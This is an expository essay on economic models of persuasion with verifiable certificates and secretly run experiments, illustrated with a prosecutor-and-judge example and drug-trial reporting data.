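If the sender can already prove news better than the prior, new ways of proving things can't hurt. Escudé shows that comparing two verifiability structures then requires only their sets of floors. If one structure has all the floors of another, the sender does at least as well under it, whatever the sender's payoff and the prior. If it lacks one of the other's floors, some sender does worse. The three grades have floors at 0, 0.4 and 0.7, and the pass/fail certificate has floors at 0 and 0.5. Neither set contains the other, so neither structure is better for every sender. The prosecutor prefers pass/fail, but would prefer the three grades if the judge convicted only at 0.7 or above. If the certifier split the middle grade at 0.5, the prosecutor could again win 60 percent of cases.

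A structure gives every sender in Escudé's model its commitment payoff if and only if every posterior is the floor of some message. Exact certificates meet this condition, with or without a right to stay silent. So do certificates of the form "at least s," if they are available for every s. The sender must be able to prove that its evidence is no weaker than it claims, but it doesn't have to rule out stronger evidence. With such certificates, a sender that runs one experiment can get its commitment payoff even if the receiver doesn't see which experiment it chose and the sender has no duty to report.

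The receiver prefers nearly the opposite. She gets full information from every sender that isn't already getting its best possible payoff at the prior if and only if the only floors are 0 and 1. With those floors, a sender can prove that it is certain but can't prove any lower level of confidence. The prosecutor then wants to be certain of guilt as often as possible. The most he can achieve is 30 percent of cases, and only with a test that identifies every guilty defendant, so he learns the truth and the judge gets all 100 verdicts right.

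Escudé interprets this as the receiver committing to check only claims of conclusive good news. If the receiver also checked weaker claims, the sender could prove them and might stop investigating sooner. But the judge has to be able to stick to this policy, even though she would want to convict if she received a certificate of 0.6. The policy also depends on the prosecutor being able to discover the whole truth for free. If no test could establish guilt with certainty, the judge would acquit everyone.

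The results also assume that the sender can choose any experiment. Suppose the only test available leaves the posterior at 0 or 0.6. A middle grade can then only mean 0.6, so the judge convicts on it and the prosecutor wins 50 percent of cases, more than the 43 percent he wins with three grades when he can secretly run any test. The results also depend on having two states and a sender who always prefers higher beliefs. Escudé notes that outside this setting, worsening the meaning of one message might also reduce the chance of sending a good one.

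### A judge who keeps count

The secret switch that ruined the middle grade would have raised the share of defendants with that grade from 60 to 75 percent. A judge with a single case can't notice this, but one who saw the totals over many cases could. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu 2022) studies a receiver who sees how often the sender uses each message but not how the sender assigns messages to cases. The sender in this model doesn't have to prove its findings, so it can misstate any of them as long as the totals stay the same.

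When the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, every disclosure policy is credible in this sense. The prosecutor can announce that he will flag 60 of every 100 defendants, including all the guilty ones. If he swapped a guilty defendant for an innocent one, he would still win 60 convictions, so he has no reason to do it.

But he also has no reason not to, and Lin and Liu's other examples show how much this indifference matters. A used-car dealer faces the same numbers, with good cars in place of guilty defendants and buyers in place of the judge. The dealer gets 2 for selling any car and 1 for keeping a good one. If buyers trusted a policy of passing every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones, the dealer would instead fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones, which leaves the numbers of passes and fails unchanged. Buyers expect this, so no cars sell. A school that prefers to place its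 abler students doesn't want to make such a swap and gets its full commitment payoff. A prosecutor who would even slightly rather convict the guilty is in the same position as the school.

### When checking the test costs something

So far the judge has been able to read a certificate without effort, but in practice it takes effort to find out how good a test is. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, cites a survey in which 69 percent of 562 judges reported cases in the previous three years where jurors had fallen asleep. In his model, the receiver sees the outcome of the sender's one experiment and then decides whether to make the effort to learn its design (its error rates). He finds that if the sender can choose any design, persuasion is impossible when learning the design takes any effort, however little.

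Felgenhauer's model starts from even odds and charges the sender for experiments, but the argument also applies to the courtroom example. Suppose the judge sees a flag and can pay a small amount to find out which test produced it. If she never checks, the prosecutor runs a test that flags everyone, so she learns nothing from a flag and acquits. If she sometimes checks, his best informative test is still the one that raises her probability of guilt to exactly 0.5. After a flag, that probability is 0.5 if he used this test and 0.3 if he used the uninformative one. Acquitting is the best verdict at 0.3 and as good as convicting at 0.5, so she gains nothing by checking. She therefore won't pay, and he wins no cases. If checking were free, she would have no reason to refuse it, and he could win 60 percent of cases.

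The prosecutor could solve this by promising a test good enough to be worth checking, or the judge could by promising to reject evidence that only just justifies a conviction, but neither can commit to this. Felgenhauer shows that if the judge could commit to a minimum posterior probability of guilt for convicting after a check, she would choose 1, the same standard of certainty that Escudé finds best for the receiver.

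Limiting the prosecutor's choice of tests can also help. Felgenhauer gives an example in which the sender can run only a test that reveals the truth or one that always gives a favorable result. In the courtroom, suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge and a check costs her 0.04. There is then an equilibrium in which the prosecutor runs the revealing test about 97 percent of the time and the judge checks 70 percent of flags:

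- When she sees a flag, there is a 10 percent chance that it came from the worthless test. In that case, checking lets her acquit instead of convict, which raises her chance of being right from 0.3 to 0.7. The check is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to her, exactly what it costs.
- The revealing test wins him 30 percent of cases. The worthless test always produces a flag, but it wins only when she doesn't check, which is also 30 percent of the time.

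The prosecutor wins 30 percent of cases instead of none because he can no longer design a test that is only just good enough. Felgenhauer suggests that court procedure may impose this kind of limit by restricting the arguments prosecutors can present and the questions they can ask.

Persuasion can also become possible again if the prosecutor can run more tests in secret. If the judge pays to check a flag and finds an unexpectedly weak test, she can then suspect that he is hiding a worse result from another test and acquit. The threat of acquittal can push him to use a test good enough to be worth checking.

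## When the receiver does not know how many experiments were run

With exact certificates, a prosecutor who runs one test in secret still wins 60 percent of cases. Now suppose he can run two tests. The judge knows this, but she sees only the results he chooses to show her, each with a certificate of the test's design and error rates.

If the judge convicts on a flag from the usual test, which flags 3/7 of innocent defendants, the prosecutor will run it twice and show her a flag whenever he gets one. Both runs clear an innocent defendant with probability (4/7)², or about 0.33. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor can show a flag for all 30 guilty ones and about 47 of the 70 innocent ones, so the probability of guilt after a flag is only 30/77, or about 0.39. The judge can work this out in advance, so she acquits.

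The prosecutor can solve the problem with a stricter test, one that gives an innocent defendant a 3/7 chance of at least one flag in two tries. If each try flags an innocent defendant with probability f, then (1 − f)² must equal 4/7, so f is about 0.244. The first try flags about 17 of the 70 innocent defendants, and the second flags about 13 of the others. Together, the two tries again flag 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, so the judge's posterior after a flag is 0.5 and she convicts 60 percent of the time.

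If one flag from the stricter test were the only evidence, the probability of guilt would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.244), or about 0.64. This is the face-value belief. *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2021) uses "face value" in a similar way for academic papers. An editor can judge how strong a regression would be if it were the only one the author ran, but can't see whether it was. The judge discounts 0.64 to 0.5 because she knows the prosecutor had two chances to get a flag.

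The more tests he can run, the stricter each one has to be:

| Tests he can run | Chance that each test flags an innocent defendant | Face-value belief after one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.028 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

In every row, the judge's posterior after a flag is 0.5 and the prosecutor wins 60 percent of cases. The stronger certificates only make up for the extra tries, so the judge is no better informed.

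Statisticians face a similar problem when researchers try several analyses and publish the one that gives a significant result. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, McCloskey and Michaillat (2020) calculate how high the bar for statistical significance should be if researchers respond to it. Using evidence from the social and medical sciences, they find that a two-sided test at the 5 percent level should require a test statistic of 2.57, roughly the usual bar for the 1 percent level, instead of 1.96.

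### A random and hidden number of tests

The judge doesn't need to know exactly how many tests the prosecutor can run. In the model that Arieli and Stewart first circulated in November 2025, she knows only how likely each number is. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance determines how many experiments the sender can run, and only the sender learns this number, its capacity.
2. The sender designs that many experiments, however it likes.
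3. Chance settles the state and then the outcome of each experiment. Given the state, the outcomes are independent of each other.
4. The sender sees all the outcomes and discloses as many or as few as it likes, each with the design of the experiment that produced it.
5. The receiver sees only what the sender discloses, then acts.

In one of their examples, a drug company applying for approval chooses which trials to run and which to include in its application. A shortage of patients or a delay in recruitment may limit the number of trials, and the regulator can't see how many the company could have run.

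Suppose the prosecutor is equally likely to have one test or two. He now needs a test that flags 32 percent of innocent defendants, so a flag has a face-value belief of about 0.57. A prosecutor with one test wins 52 percent of cases, and one with two tests wins 68 percent, so the average is still 60 percent. The judge can't tell which prosecutor she faces, so she treats their flags alike. The prosecutor with one test would like to prove that he isn't hiding another result, but he can't.

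In Arieli and Stewart's example, a company wants a customer to adopt its product, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The customer's payoff is 1 if she adopts a good product, −3 if she adopts a bad one, and 0 if she doesn't adopt, so she adopts if the probability that the product is good is at least 3/4. With commitment, the company would use a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones, and she would adopt two-thirds of the time.

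In the example, the company can always run one test, and after each test, with probability r, it can't run any more. It can still get its commitment payoff by repeating a test that passes every good product and passes a bad one with probability r / (r + 2). If r is 1/2, the company can run two tests on average, and each passes a bad product 20 percent of the time. A company with one test gets 20 percent of bad products adopted, one with two tests gets 36 percent, and one with three gets 49 percent. The average over all possible numbers of tests is exactly one-third. Taken at face value, a pass implies a 5/6 probability that the product is good, which the customer discounts to 3/4.

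### The punishing action

The prosecutor's plan works only if the judge rejects flags from weaker tests. If she also convicted on flags from the usual test, he would go back to running it twice. So in equilibrium, she convicts on a flag from the stricter test and acquits if he shows her anything else or stays silent.

Arieli and Stewart call the response that discourages other disclosures a punishing action. It is an action, or a random choice among actions, that meets two conditions:

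- There is some belief at which it is the receiver's best response.
- In every state, the sender likes it no better than any of the actions in the commitment outcome.

Their first theorem is that if a punishing action exists and the sender can always run at least one experiment, the sender gets the commitment payoff in some equilibrium. For simplicity, they assume there is only one commitment outcome. The result holds for any distribution of capacity, and still holds if the sender can see each outcome before designing the next experiment.

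A sender with transparent motives always faces a punishing action, because the action it likes least in the commitment outcome qualifies. For the prosecutor, this is acquittal. In equilibrium, even when there are more than two actions, the sender uses a single experiment with one outcome for each action in the commitment outcome. It repeats the experiment as many times as it can and discloses only the outcome that leads to the action it likes best. It gains nothing from learning anything else in secret, because it ranks the actions the same way whatever it knows.

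To design this experiment, let ν_k be the probability that the sender can run k experiments, and define

G(t) = ν_1 t + ν_2 t² + ν_3 t³ + …

If each run has probability t of giving an outcome no better than a certain level, G(t) is the probability that the best of all the runs is no better than that level. The commitment outcome determines this probability for each level in each state. Since G rises continuously from 0 to 1, some t gives the required value. In the courtroom, an innocent defendant must go unflagged with probability 4/7. The probability t that a single test does not flag the defendant must then satisfy t² = 4/7 if there are exactly two tests, or (t + t²)/2 = 4/7 if one or two tests are equally likely.

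The result depends on whether experiments are free. *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) studies a sender who pays for each secret experiment and decides after each result whether to run another. In every equilibrium where no other equilibrium is better for both sides, the sender persuades the receiver less often than with public experiments, and the receiver gets better information.

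### When secret knowledge is useful

A sender whose payoff depends on the state may want to know the truth even if it never discloses it. Arieli and Stewart give an example in which the sender's and receiver's interests are opposed. To make it concrete, suppose one of a company's two plants is polluting, each with probability 1/2, and neither the company nor an inspector knows which. The inspector visits only one plant if she is at least two-thirds sure it is the polluter, and otherwise visits both. The company gets 1.5 if she visits only the clean plant, and nothing otherwise.

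With commitment, the company would use a test that identifies the polluting plant two-thirds of the time. The inspector would visit the plant the test indicated and be wrong a third of the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. Without commitment, the company wants to send her away from whichever plant it suspects. Visiting both plants gives the company nothing in either state, so it is a punishing action and the theorem applies.

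Suppose the company can run exactly three tests. If two point north and one points south, the company thinks the north plant is the polluter and discloses the finding that points south. The company can show a misleading finding so often that the tests must be more accurate to compensate. If each test is right about 85 percent of the time, the inspector is again wrong a third of the time. If the company instead used one test to learn the truth for certain and chose a finding from the other two, it would have a misleading finding to show only 28 percent of the time, so it prefers to run three copies of the same test.

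When capacity is random, the best strategy can depend on the number of tests and on their results, and there may be no simple formula for the experiment. Arieli and Stewart instead prove that a suitable one exists:

- They start with a candidate experiment that has one outcome for each action in the commitment outcome. The receiver responds to each outcome with the matching action, and to anything else with the punishing action.
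- They work out what the sender would do. With k experiments, it either runs k copies of the candidate, or runs k − 1 copies and uses the last experiment to learn the state. No other strategy can do better, because a different experiment is useful only for what it tells the sender privately, and nothing tells the sender more than the truth.
- They compare how often the sender discloses each outcome in each state with how often the receiver takes the matching action in the commitment outcome.
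- They adjust the candidate by a small fraction of the difference, making an outcome more likely if the sender discloses it too rarely and less likely if the sender discloses it too often.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some experiment unchanged, provided the sender may randomize when indifferent. For that experiment the difference is zero, so what the sender discloses reproduces the commitment outcome exactly.

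### Evidence that points the wrong way

In another of Arieli and Stewart's examples, this method produces an experiment after which the receiver concludes the opposite of what the disclosed finding supports at face value.

In one example, an adviser's client bets on whether a market will rise or fall, and the two outcomes are equally likely at the start. She makes a small bet on the direction she thinks more likely, or a large one if she is more than two-thirds sure. The adviser gains 1/2 if she makes a small bet in the right direction and loses 1/2 otherwise. He therefore wants her to be right as often as possible without becoming sure enough to make a large bet. With commitment, he would use a test that leaves her exactly two-thirds sure.

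Suppose he can run exactly three tests in secret. He might use tests that are each right 61 percent of the time and disclose the majority finding, which would be right two-thirds of the time. But he could do better by using one test to learn the truth and then looking for a correct finding from the other two, which he would get about 85 percent of the time. A client who expected this would be 85 percent sure and would make a large bet, which he doesn't want.

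The solution is to use two tests that are each right only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. If the market will rise, the adviser discloses a "rise" finding unless both tests indicate "fall," so he discloses one with probability 1 − 0.577² = 2/3. If the market will fall, he discloses a "rise" finding only if both tests indicate "rise," which has probability 0.577² = 1/3. Because the client learns more from his decision to show her a "rise" finding than from the finding itself, she is two-thirds sure that the market will rise, whereas she would be only 42 percent sure if she took the finding at face value.

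The adviser has no reason to change his plan. If he used all three tests to look for findings and never learned the truth, he could point her in the right direction only about half the time. But the plan relies on the client knowing that he has learned the truth and knowing how he chooses what to show her. It is hard to see how a real client would learn to read evidence this way without long experience with the same adviser.

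### Without a punishing action

The theorem can fail if there is no response that the sender dislikes in every state. Suppose a car dealer prefers to sell a bad car but keep a good one. He gets 1 for keeping any car, about 0.71 for selling a good one, and about 1.71 for selling a bad one. These numbers are one case of a more general example in Arieli and Stewart. A car is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer buys if he believes the probability that it is good is at least 2/3. The dealer dislikes a refusal only when the car is bad, and a purchase only when it is good.

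With commitment, the dealer would use a test that passes every good car and half of the bad ones. He would sell every car that passed, and his average payoff would be 1.03. Suppose instead that he runs his tests in secret and is equally likely to have one or two. The commitment outcome can't arise in equilibrium, for the following reason:

- In the commitment outcome, the only cars he fails to sell are ones he knows are bad. He would rather sell those, so if silence ever led to a sale, he would stay silent about them. Silence must therefore mean no sale.
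- This lets him keep any car by staying silent, so a dealer with one test gets at least 1 on average.
- A dealer with two tests could copy the one-test dealer's test and use the other to learn the truth. If the car is good, he stays silent and gets 1 instead of 0.71. Good cars come up half the time, so this raises his average payoff by about 0.15.
- The average over both dealers would then be at least 1.07, which is impossible because no equilibrium can beat the commitment payoff of 1.03.

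A plan that would have served the dealer well on average fails because he is tempted to keep the good cars. If he could commit, he would promise to sell them.

### When there may be no test to run

So far the sender has always been able to run at least one experiment. If it sometimes can't run any, a receiver who sees no disclosure can't tell whether the sender has no results or is withholding bad ones.

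Arieli and Stewart's second theorem gives the exact condition for a sender with transparent motives. Take the action in the commitment outcome that the sender likes least, and find the probability that the receiver takes it in each state. The sender can get its commitment payoff in equilibrium if and only if the probability of having no experiment is no higher than the lowest of these probabilities. (The theorem assumes that the sender likes every other action in the commitment outcome strictly better.)

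This is because silence must lead to the action the sender likes least. If it led to anything better, a sender with bad results would stay silent too. A sender that can't run any experiments is always silent, so in every state the receiver must take that action with at least the probability that the sender can't run any.

In the courtroom, the action is acquittal. Under the commitment outcome, the judge acquits 4/7 of innocent defendants but no guilty ones, so the lowest probability of acquittal is 0. The result therefore fails if there is any chance that the prosecutor has no test, although a small chance lowers his payoff only slightly. Some of the defendants he can't test are guilty, and the judge acquits them because silence must lead to acquittal.

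Other senders can often lack an experiment and still earn as much as they would with commitment. The fund adviser from earlier earns 2 for a small investment, which requires a posterior of 0.4, and 3 for a large one, which requires 0.8. The prior is 0.5. With commitment, she would bring the client's posterior to 0.4 three-quarters of the time and to 0.8 otherwise, earning 2.25 on average. The client would then make a small investment in 60 percent of good funds and 90 percent of bad ones. The adviser can therefore get 2.25 even if, up to 60 percent of the time, she has no way to test a fund.

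At exactly 60 percent, the numbers work out as follows for 100 funds:

| | Good funds | Bad funds | Probability that a fund is good | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser shows a favorable result | 20 | 5 | 0.8 | Large |
| Adviser is silent after a test | 0 | 15 | | Small |
| Adviser is silent because she has no test | 30 | 30 | | Small |
| All silent cases together | 30 | 45 | 0.4 | Small |

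The client can't tell the silent cases apart, so she makes a small investment in all 75. If the adviser can test more often than this, the commitment outcome requires that some good funds she could test receive only a small investment. The adviser would rather prove that these funds are good, so the client has to disregard even conclusive proof to sustain the outcome. Arieli and Stewart's main definition of equilibrium allows this because it doesn't restrict what the receiver believes after an unexpected disclosure, but stricter definitions rule it out.

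The polluting company can't achieve the commitment outcome if there is any chance that it has no test. In that outcome, the inspector always visits exactly one plant, so she must also visit exactly one when the company is silent. Suppose she visits the south plant. The company would then stay silent whenever it thought the north plant was the more likely polluter. It would send her north only when it thought the north plant was no more than 50 percent likely to be the polluter, but she needs to be at least two-thirds sure before she visits that plant alone.

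### One equilibrium among many

Arieli and Stewart prove that an equilibrium with the commitment payoff exists, but not that the sender and receiver will end up in it. The prosecutor could guarantee himself a payoff of 0.6 when the judge could see which test he chose. He no longer can, because how she interprets a flag depends on what she thinks he is hiding.

For example, suppose the prosecutor can run two tests, and the judge convicts only if he shows her conclusive proof of guilt or a flag from a test that flags 10 percent of innocent defendants. She treats any other evidence as a sign that he is hiding proof of innocence. His best response is to run the 10 percent test twice. He gets flags for all 30 guilty defendants and about 13 innocent ones, so he wins 43 percent of cases and she gets 87 percent of verdicts right. This is also an equilibrium, and she prefers it to the one in which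 he wins 60 percent.

Depending on which test the judge accepts, the prosecutor's conviction rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Under the main definition it could also be 0, because the judge could respond to every disclosure, including proof of guilt, by deciding that the defendant is innocent. That is not a sensible way to read proof. If she has to believe proof, the prosecutor can always win at least the 30 percent of cases in which the defendant is guilty.

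The prosecutor's good equilibrium doesn't depend on the judge ignoring proof, since his test already flags every guilty defendant. But requiring her to believe proof doesn't rule out the worse equilibria. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a related model with a stricter definition of equilibrium. If the receiver thinks the sender's capacity could be arbitrarily large, their model has an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything and gets only the full-disclosure payoff. They find that the usual criteria for choosing among equilibria in disclosure games do little to narrow the set, and leave open whether better criteria exist.

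## When a public experiment can be followed by secret ones

Many senders investigate partly in public and partly in secret. A drug company registers a trial before it seeks approval, so the regulator sees the design and the result. Once the drug is on sale, the company can run more trials (Phase 4 trials) that outsiders may never hear about. Dai and colleagues built their model with this case in mind. The game runs as follows:

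1. The sender chooses an experiment, and both sides see the choice and the outcome.
2. The sender alone learns its capacity, which here means the number of further experiments it can run. This may be zero.
3. The sender runs as many of these as it likes, in secret, and sees each outcome before it designs the next experiment.
4. It discloses as many or as few of the secret outcomes as it likes, each with the design of the experiment that produced it.
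5. The receiver acts.

The sender has transparent motives. It can always get its full-disclosure payoff by revealing the state in the public experiment, and it can never get more than its commitment payoff. It would reach the commitment payoff if it could run its best experiment in public and then stop, but the receiver can't see whether it has stopped.

### A known capacity does no harm

Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor can run exactly two secret tests after the public one. The public test flags the defendant, but the judge suspects that the prosecutor has since found proof of innocence and hidden it. The prosecutor can remove this suspicion by running two worthless tests, such as coin tosses, and showing her both results. She has then seen every result he could have, so she relies on the public test alone and convicts.

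Dai and colleagues show that if the receiver knows the capacity, whatever it is, the sender gets the commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The same argument works without a public test if the sender has at least one secret test. It therefore rules out the earlier equilibrium in which the prosecutor had two secret tests and won only 43 percent of cases. He could instead show the judge a flag from the usual test along with the result of a coin toss, which would leave him no third result to hide.

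A worthless test can reassure people here only because it uses up one of a known number of chances to run a test. A drug company can't reassure doctors this way if the doctors don't know how many trials it could have run.

### Credible and non-credible beliefs

Uncertainty about capacity hurts some senders and not others. In Dai and colleagues' main example, the receiver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. Suppose the sender is a drug company and the receiver is a group of doctors. The doctors don't prescribe the company's new drug (worth 0) if the probability that it is good is below 1/3, prescribe it only for severe cases (worth 2) if the probability is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and prescribe it for everyone (worth 3) if it is at least 2/3. The prior probability that the drug is good is 0.2.

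With commitment, the company would use a trial that passes every good drug and half of the bad ones. After a pass, the posterior probability that the drug is good is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, and after a fail it is 0. The drug passes 60 percent of the time, so the commitment payoff is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The full-disclosure payoff is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

Now suppose that after a pass, the company can run a secret trial that reveals whether the drug is good. One time in three, the drug is good, and the company can prove it and earn 3 instead of 2. Otherwise it says nothing. If doctors still trusted a pass with no further evidence, the secret trial would raise the company's average payoff after a pass from 2 to 2⅓.

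Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender can't gain by proving any of the states that the belief leaves possible:

v(q) ≥ v(θ) for every state θ that has positive probability under q

Here v(q) is the sender's payoff when the receiver holds belief q, and v(θ) is its payoff when the receiver knows the state is θ. The posterior of 1/3 is non-credible, because the company earns 2 there and could earn 3 by proving the drug is good. The posterior of 0 is credible, because it leaves only one state possible. In this example, every belief above 0 and below 2/3 is non-credible.

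Both posteriors in the courtroom example are credible. At 0.5 the prosecutor already has his conviction, so proof of guilt would gain him nothing, and at 0 the defendant is certainly innocent. There is therefore an equilibrium in which the prosecutor runs the usual test in public, runs no secret tests and wins 60 percent of cases, whatever the judge thinks about his capacity. When all his tests were secret, by contrast, he could not win that often if there was even a small chance that he had none.

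### What suspicion costs the company

Suppose the company is equally likely to have one secret trial or none. If doctors trusted a silent pass, every company with a secret trial would use it to look for better news and hide any failure. Too many bad drugs would then have silent passes, and the probability that a drug with a silent pass was good would fall below 1/3.

The company has two ways to deal with this. First, it can keep the same public trial and, if it has a secret one, use it for a worthless experiment and disclose the result, as the prosecutor did with his coin tosses. But a company without a secret trial can't prove that it has none. To keep companies that have one from staying silent, doctors must prescribe the drug after only half of the passes with no second result disclosed. A company without a secret trial then earns an average of 1 after a pass instead of 2, and the overall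 average is 0.6 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9.

The other way is to make the public trial stricter, so that it passes every good drug but only 5/16 of the bad ones. The posterior after a pass is then 4/9. A company with a secret trial uses it to look for a finding that raises the posterior to 2/3. For 200 drugs, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Good drugs | Bad drugs | Probability that a drug is good | Payoff per drug |
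|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, and a favorable secret result | 20 | 10 | 2/3 | 3 |
| Pass, and a hidden secret result | 0 | 15 | | 2 |
| Pass, and no secret trial | 20 | 25 | | 2 |
| All silent passes together | 20 | 40 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Fail | 0 | 110 | 0 | 0 |

The average payoff is (30 × 3 + 60 × 2) / 200 = 1.05. A formula from Dai and colleagues gives this as the company's highest payoff in any equilibrium. The company loses 0.15, a quarter of what it would gain by moving from full disclosure to commitment. The doctors benefit because they can now tell apart some of the good and bad drugs that the original trial would have lumped together at 1/3.

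If p is the probability that the company has no secret trial, its best equilibrium payoff is 1.2 − 0.6p when p is below 1/3 and 0.9 + 0.3p when p is above it. The payoff is lowest, at 1.0, when p is 1/3, and it returns to 1.2 as the doctors become sure whether the company has a secret trial. Dai and colleagues show that with different payoffs and thresholds, the loss can be much larger, coming arbitrarily close to the whole difference between the commitment and full-disclosure payoffs.

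### When the sender must fall short

Dai and colleagues prove three general theorems, assuming that the sender has only one best experiment.

The first result covers monotone problems, where the sender always prefers higher actions and higher states make higher actions more attractive to the receiver. If every posterior from the best experiment is credible, then for any distribution of capacity, the sender gets the commitment payoff in some equilibrium. If at least one posterior is non-credible, then for a range of distributions, every equilibrium falls short of that payoff by at least some fixed amount. One example is a distribution in which all capacities from 0 up to a large enough number are equally likely.

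The second theorem doesn't need monotonicity, but it needs a state where proof gives the sender a strictly higher payoff than any posterior the best experiment can lead to in that state. A good drug meets this condition when the prior is below 1/3, because the best trial always leads to a posterior of 1/3 for a good drug. If the prior is between 1/3 and 2/3, the condition fails because some good drugs reach a posterior of 2/3, where the company already earns 3 and proof would earn it no more. When the condition holds, every equilibrium gives the sender less than the best experiment would, provided that enough different capacities each have more than some minimum probability.

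The proof compares companies with different capacities. Suppose some equilibrium gave an average payoff close to 1.2. For companies of nearly every capacity, a good drug would then almost always end up with a posterior near 1/3 and earn 2. A company with one more secret trial than another could copy the other's plan and use the extra trial to learn whether the drug is good, disclosing the result only if it is. It would earn 1 more on nearly every good drug, and since 20 percent of drugs are good, its average payoff would be almost 0.2 higher than the other company's.

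A company with yet another trial could do the same again. But no company can average more than 3, so the equilibrium can't exist if there are enough steps. The formal proof relies on the gain in only half of the cases where the drug is good, which makes each step worth at least 0.1, so 31 possible capacities are enough for a contradiction.

In the doctors' example, two capacities were enough to make the company fall short of its commitment payoff, but two aren't always enough. In another of Dai and colleagues' examples, the prior is 3/8, and the sender's payoff rises from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5 as the posterior reaches 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The best experiment leaves the posterior at 1/4 or 1/2, both of which are non-credible. A third of senders have no secret experiment and the rest have one. The sender can still get its commitment payoff of 2.5 by running an uninformative public experiment, followed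 by a secret one that passes every good case and 3/5 of the bad ones.

Of 24 cases, 9 are good. Senders with an experiment can show a pass in 6 good cases and 6 bad ones, so the posterior after a pass is 1/2. The other 12 cases end in silence. They are 4 bad ones that failed, plus 3 good and 5 bad ones that nobody could test, so the posterior after silence is 1/4. The best experiment would have given the same posterior after silence, and it is matched here because the senders without an experiment supply the 3 good cases. By the first theorem, this fails for some distributions of capacity.

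The third theorem shows that if the receiver considers one capacity likely enough, some equilibrium gives the sender nearly its commitment payoff. But the equilibrium in which the sender gets only its full-disclosure payoff still exists if the receiver spreads even a 0.1 percent probability over infinitely many other capacities.

### What the receiver may believe

Arieli and Stewart reach a more favorable conclusion about a similar problem. In their main theorem, a sender with transparent motives that can always run at least one secret experiment can get its commitment payoff, whether or not the posteriors are credible. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the receiver believes after an unexpected disclosure.

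Under Arieli and Stewart's main definition of equilibrium, doctors can disregard proof that a drug is good, just as the judge could disregard proof of guilt. The company would then have no reason to disclose the proof, and it could get 1.2. Dai and colleagues' definition prevents this by requiring the receiver to give no probability to a state that the evidence has ruled out. It also requires her to take the evidence at face value once she has seen as many results as the sender could have.

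Arieli and Stewart defend the looser definition by noting that an unexpected disclosure can change the receiver's estimate of the sender's capacity, and so of what the sender may be hiding. This is a good reason to discount strong evidence, but not to reject conclusive proof, which no hidden result could outweigh.

They also give a second definition, which requires the receiver to accept conclusive evidence. Under this definition, the sender can get its commitment payoff if the problem meets what they call the consistent punishment condition. For every set of states that the evidence might leave possible, this condition requires the receiver to have a response that is best for her under some belief about those states. In each of those states, the sender must like this response no better than any action that the commitment outcome leads to there.

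With transparent motives and a single best experiment, this condition is equivalent to every posterior being credible:

- If the evidence leaves only one state possible, the receiver can only respond as she would if she knew the state. For this to be no better for the sender than what it would otherwise get in that state, every posterior that leaves the state possible must be credible.
- If the evidence leaves several states possible, the receiver can assume the one that is worst for the sender. When every posterior is credible, this is always harsh enough.

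The doctors fail this test because they must prescribe the drug for everyone when the evidence leaves only "good" possible. The judge must likewise convict when the evidence leaves only "guilty" possible, but she passes because she already convicts every guilty defendant in the commitment outcome.

The two papers therefore agree about the prosecutor. They also agree that the company can't get 1.2 for every distribution of capacity if doctors must believe proof. Arieli and Stewart's positive result also holds under Dai and colleagues' stricter definition if capacity has no upper limit.

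The consistent punishment condition also covers some senders whose payoffs depend on the state. Arieli and Stewart apply it to a buyer who secretly investigates how much she values a product and then faces a monopolist. Suppose the product costs nothing to make, and she values it at 1 with probability 0.4 and at 2 with probability 0.6. If the monopolist learns nothing, it charges 2 and she gains nothing. With commitment, she would reveal a value of 2 a third of the time when she has it, and otherwise the monopolist couldn't tell whether her value was 1 or 2. It would then be willing to charge 1 when it couldn't tell, and she would gain 0.4 on average. She can get the same amount without commitment, because the monopolist can respond to any unexpected evidence by charging the highest value consistent with that evidence, so she would gain nothing.

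The disagreement over equilibrium depends heavily on evidence being completely conclusive. Arieli and Stewart point out that their two definitions are equivalent if no experiment can push the probability of any state below some small positive level. No real drug trial gives certainty, so both definitions would let doctors treat overwhelming evidence for a drug as a sign that the company was hiding even stronger evidence against it. It is hard to imagine doctors doing this. Dai and colleagues' definition would still rule out this inference in the example with at most one secret trial, because a company that disclosed that trial would have nothing left to hide.

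### How often trial results go missing

To show that the problem is real, Dai and colleagues cite figures on late reporting from DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. US law requires sponsors of certain trials to post their results on this public registry within a year of completion. By September 2019, 4,209 trials were due under rules that had taken effect in 2017. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them, or 40.9 percent, and had posted results at any time for 2,686, or 63.8 percent. (Dai and colleagues print the first number as 722, but give the correct percentage.)

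The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that regulators were enforcing it. Their figures show that a legal duty to report can have limited effect, but they don't show that sponsors hid bad news. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. The government's own trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4 percent. But once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored it.

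Results missing from the registry may appear elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials completed from 2014 to 2017. Summary results appeared in a registry for 46 percent of them, and results appeared in a published article for 69 percent.

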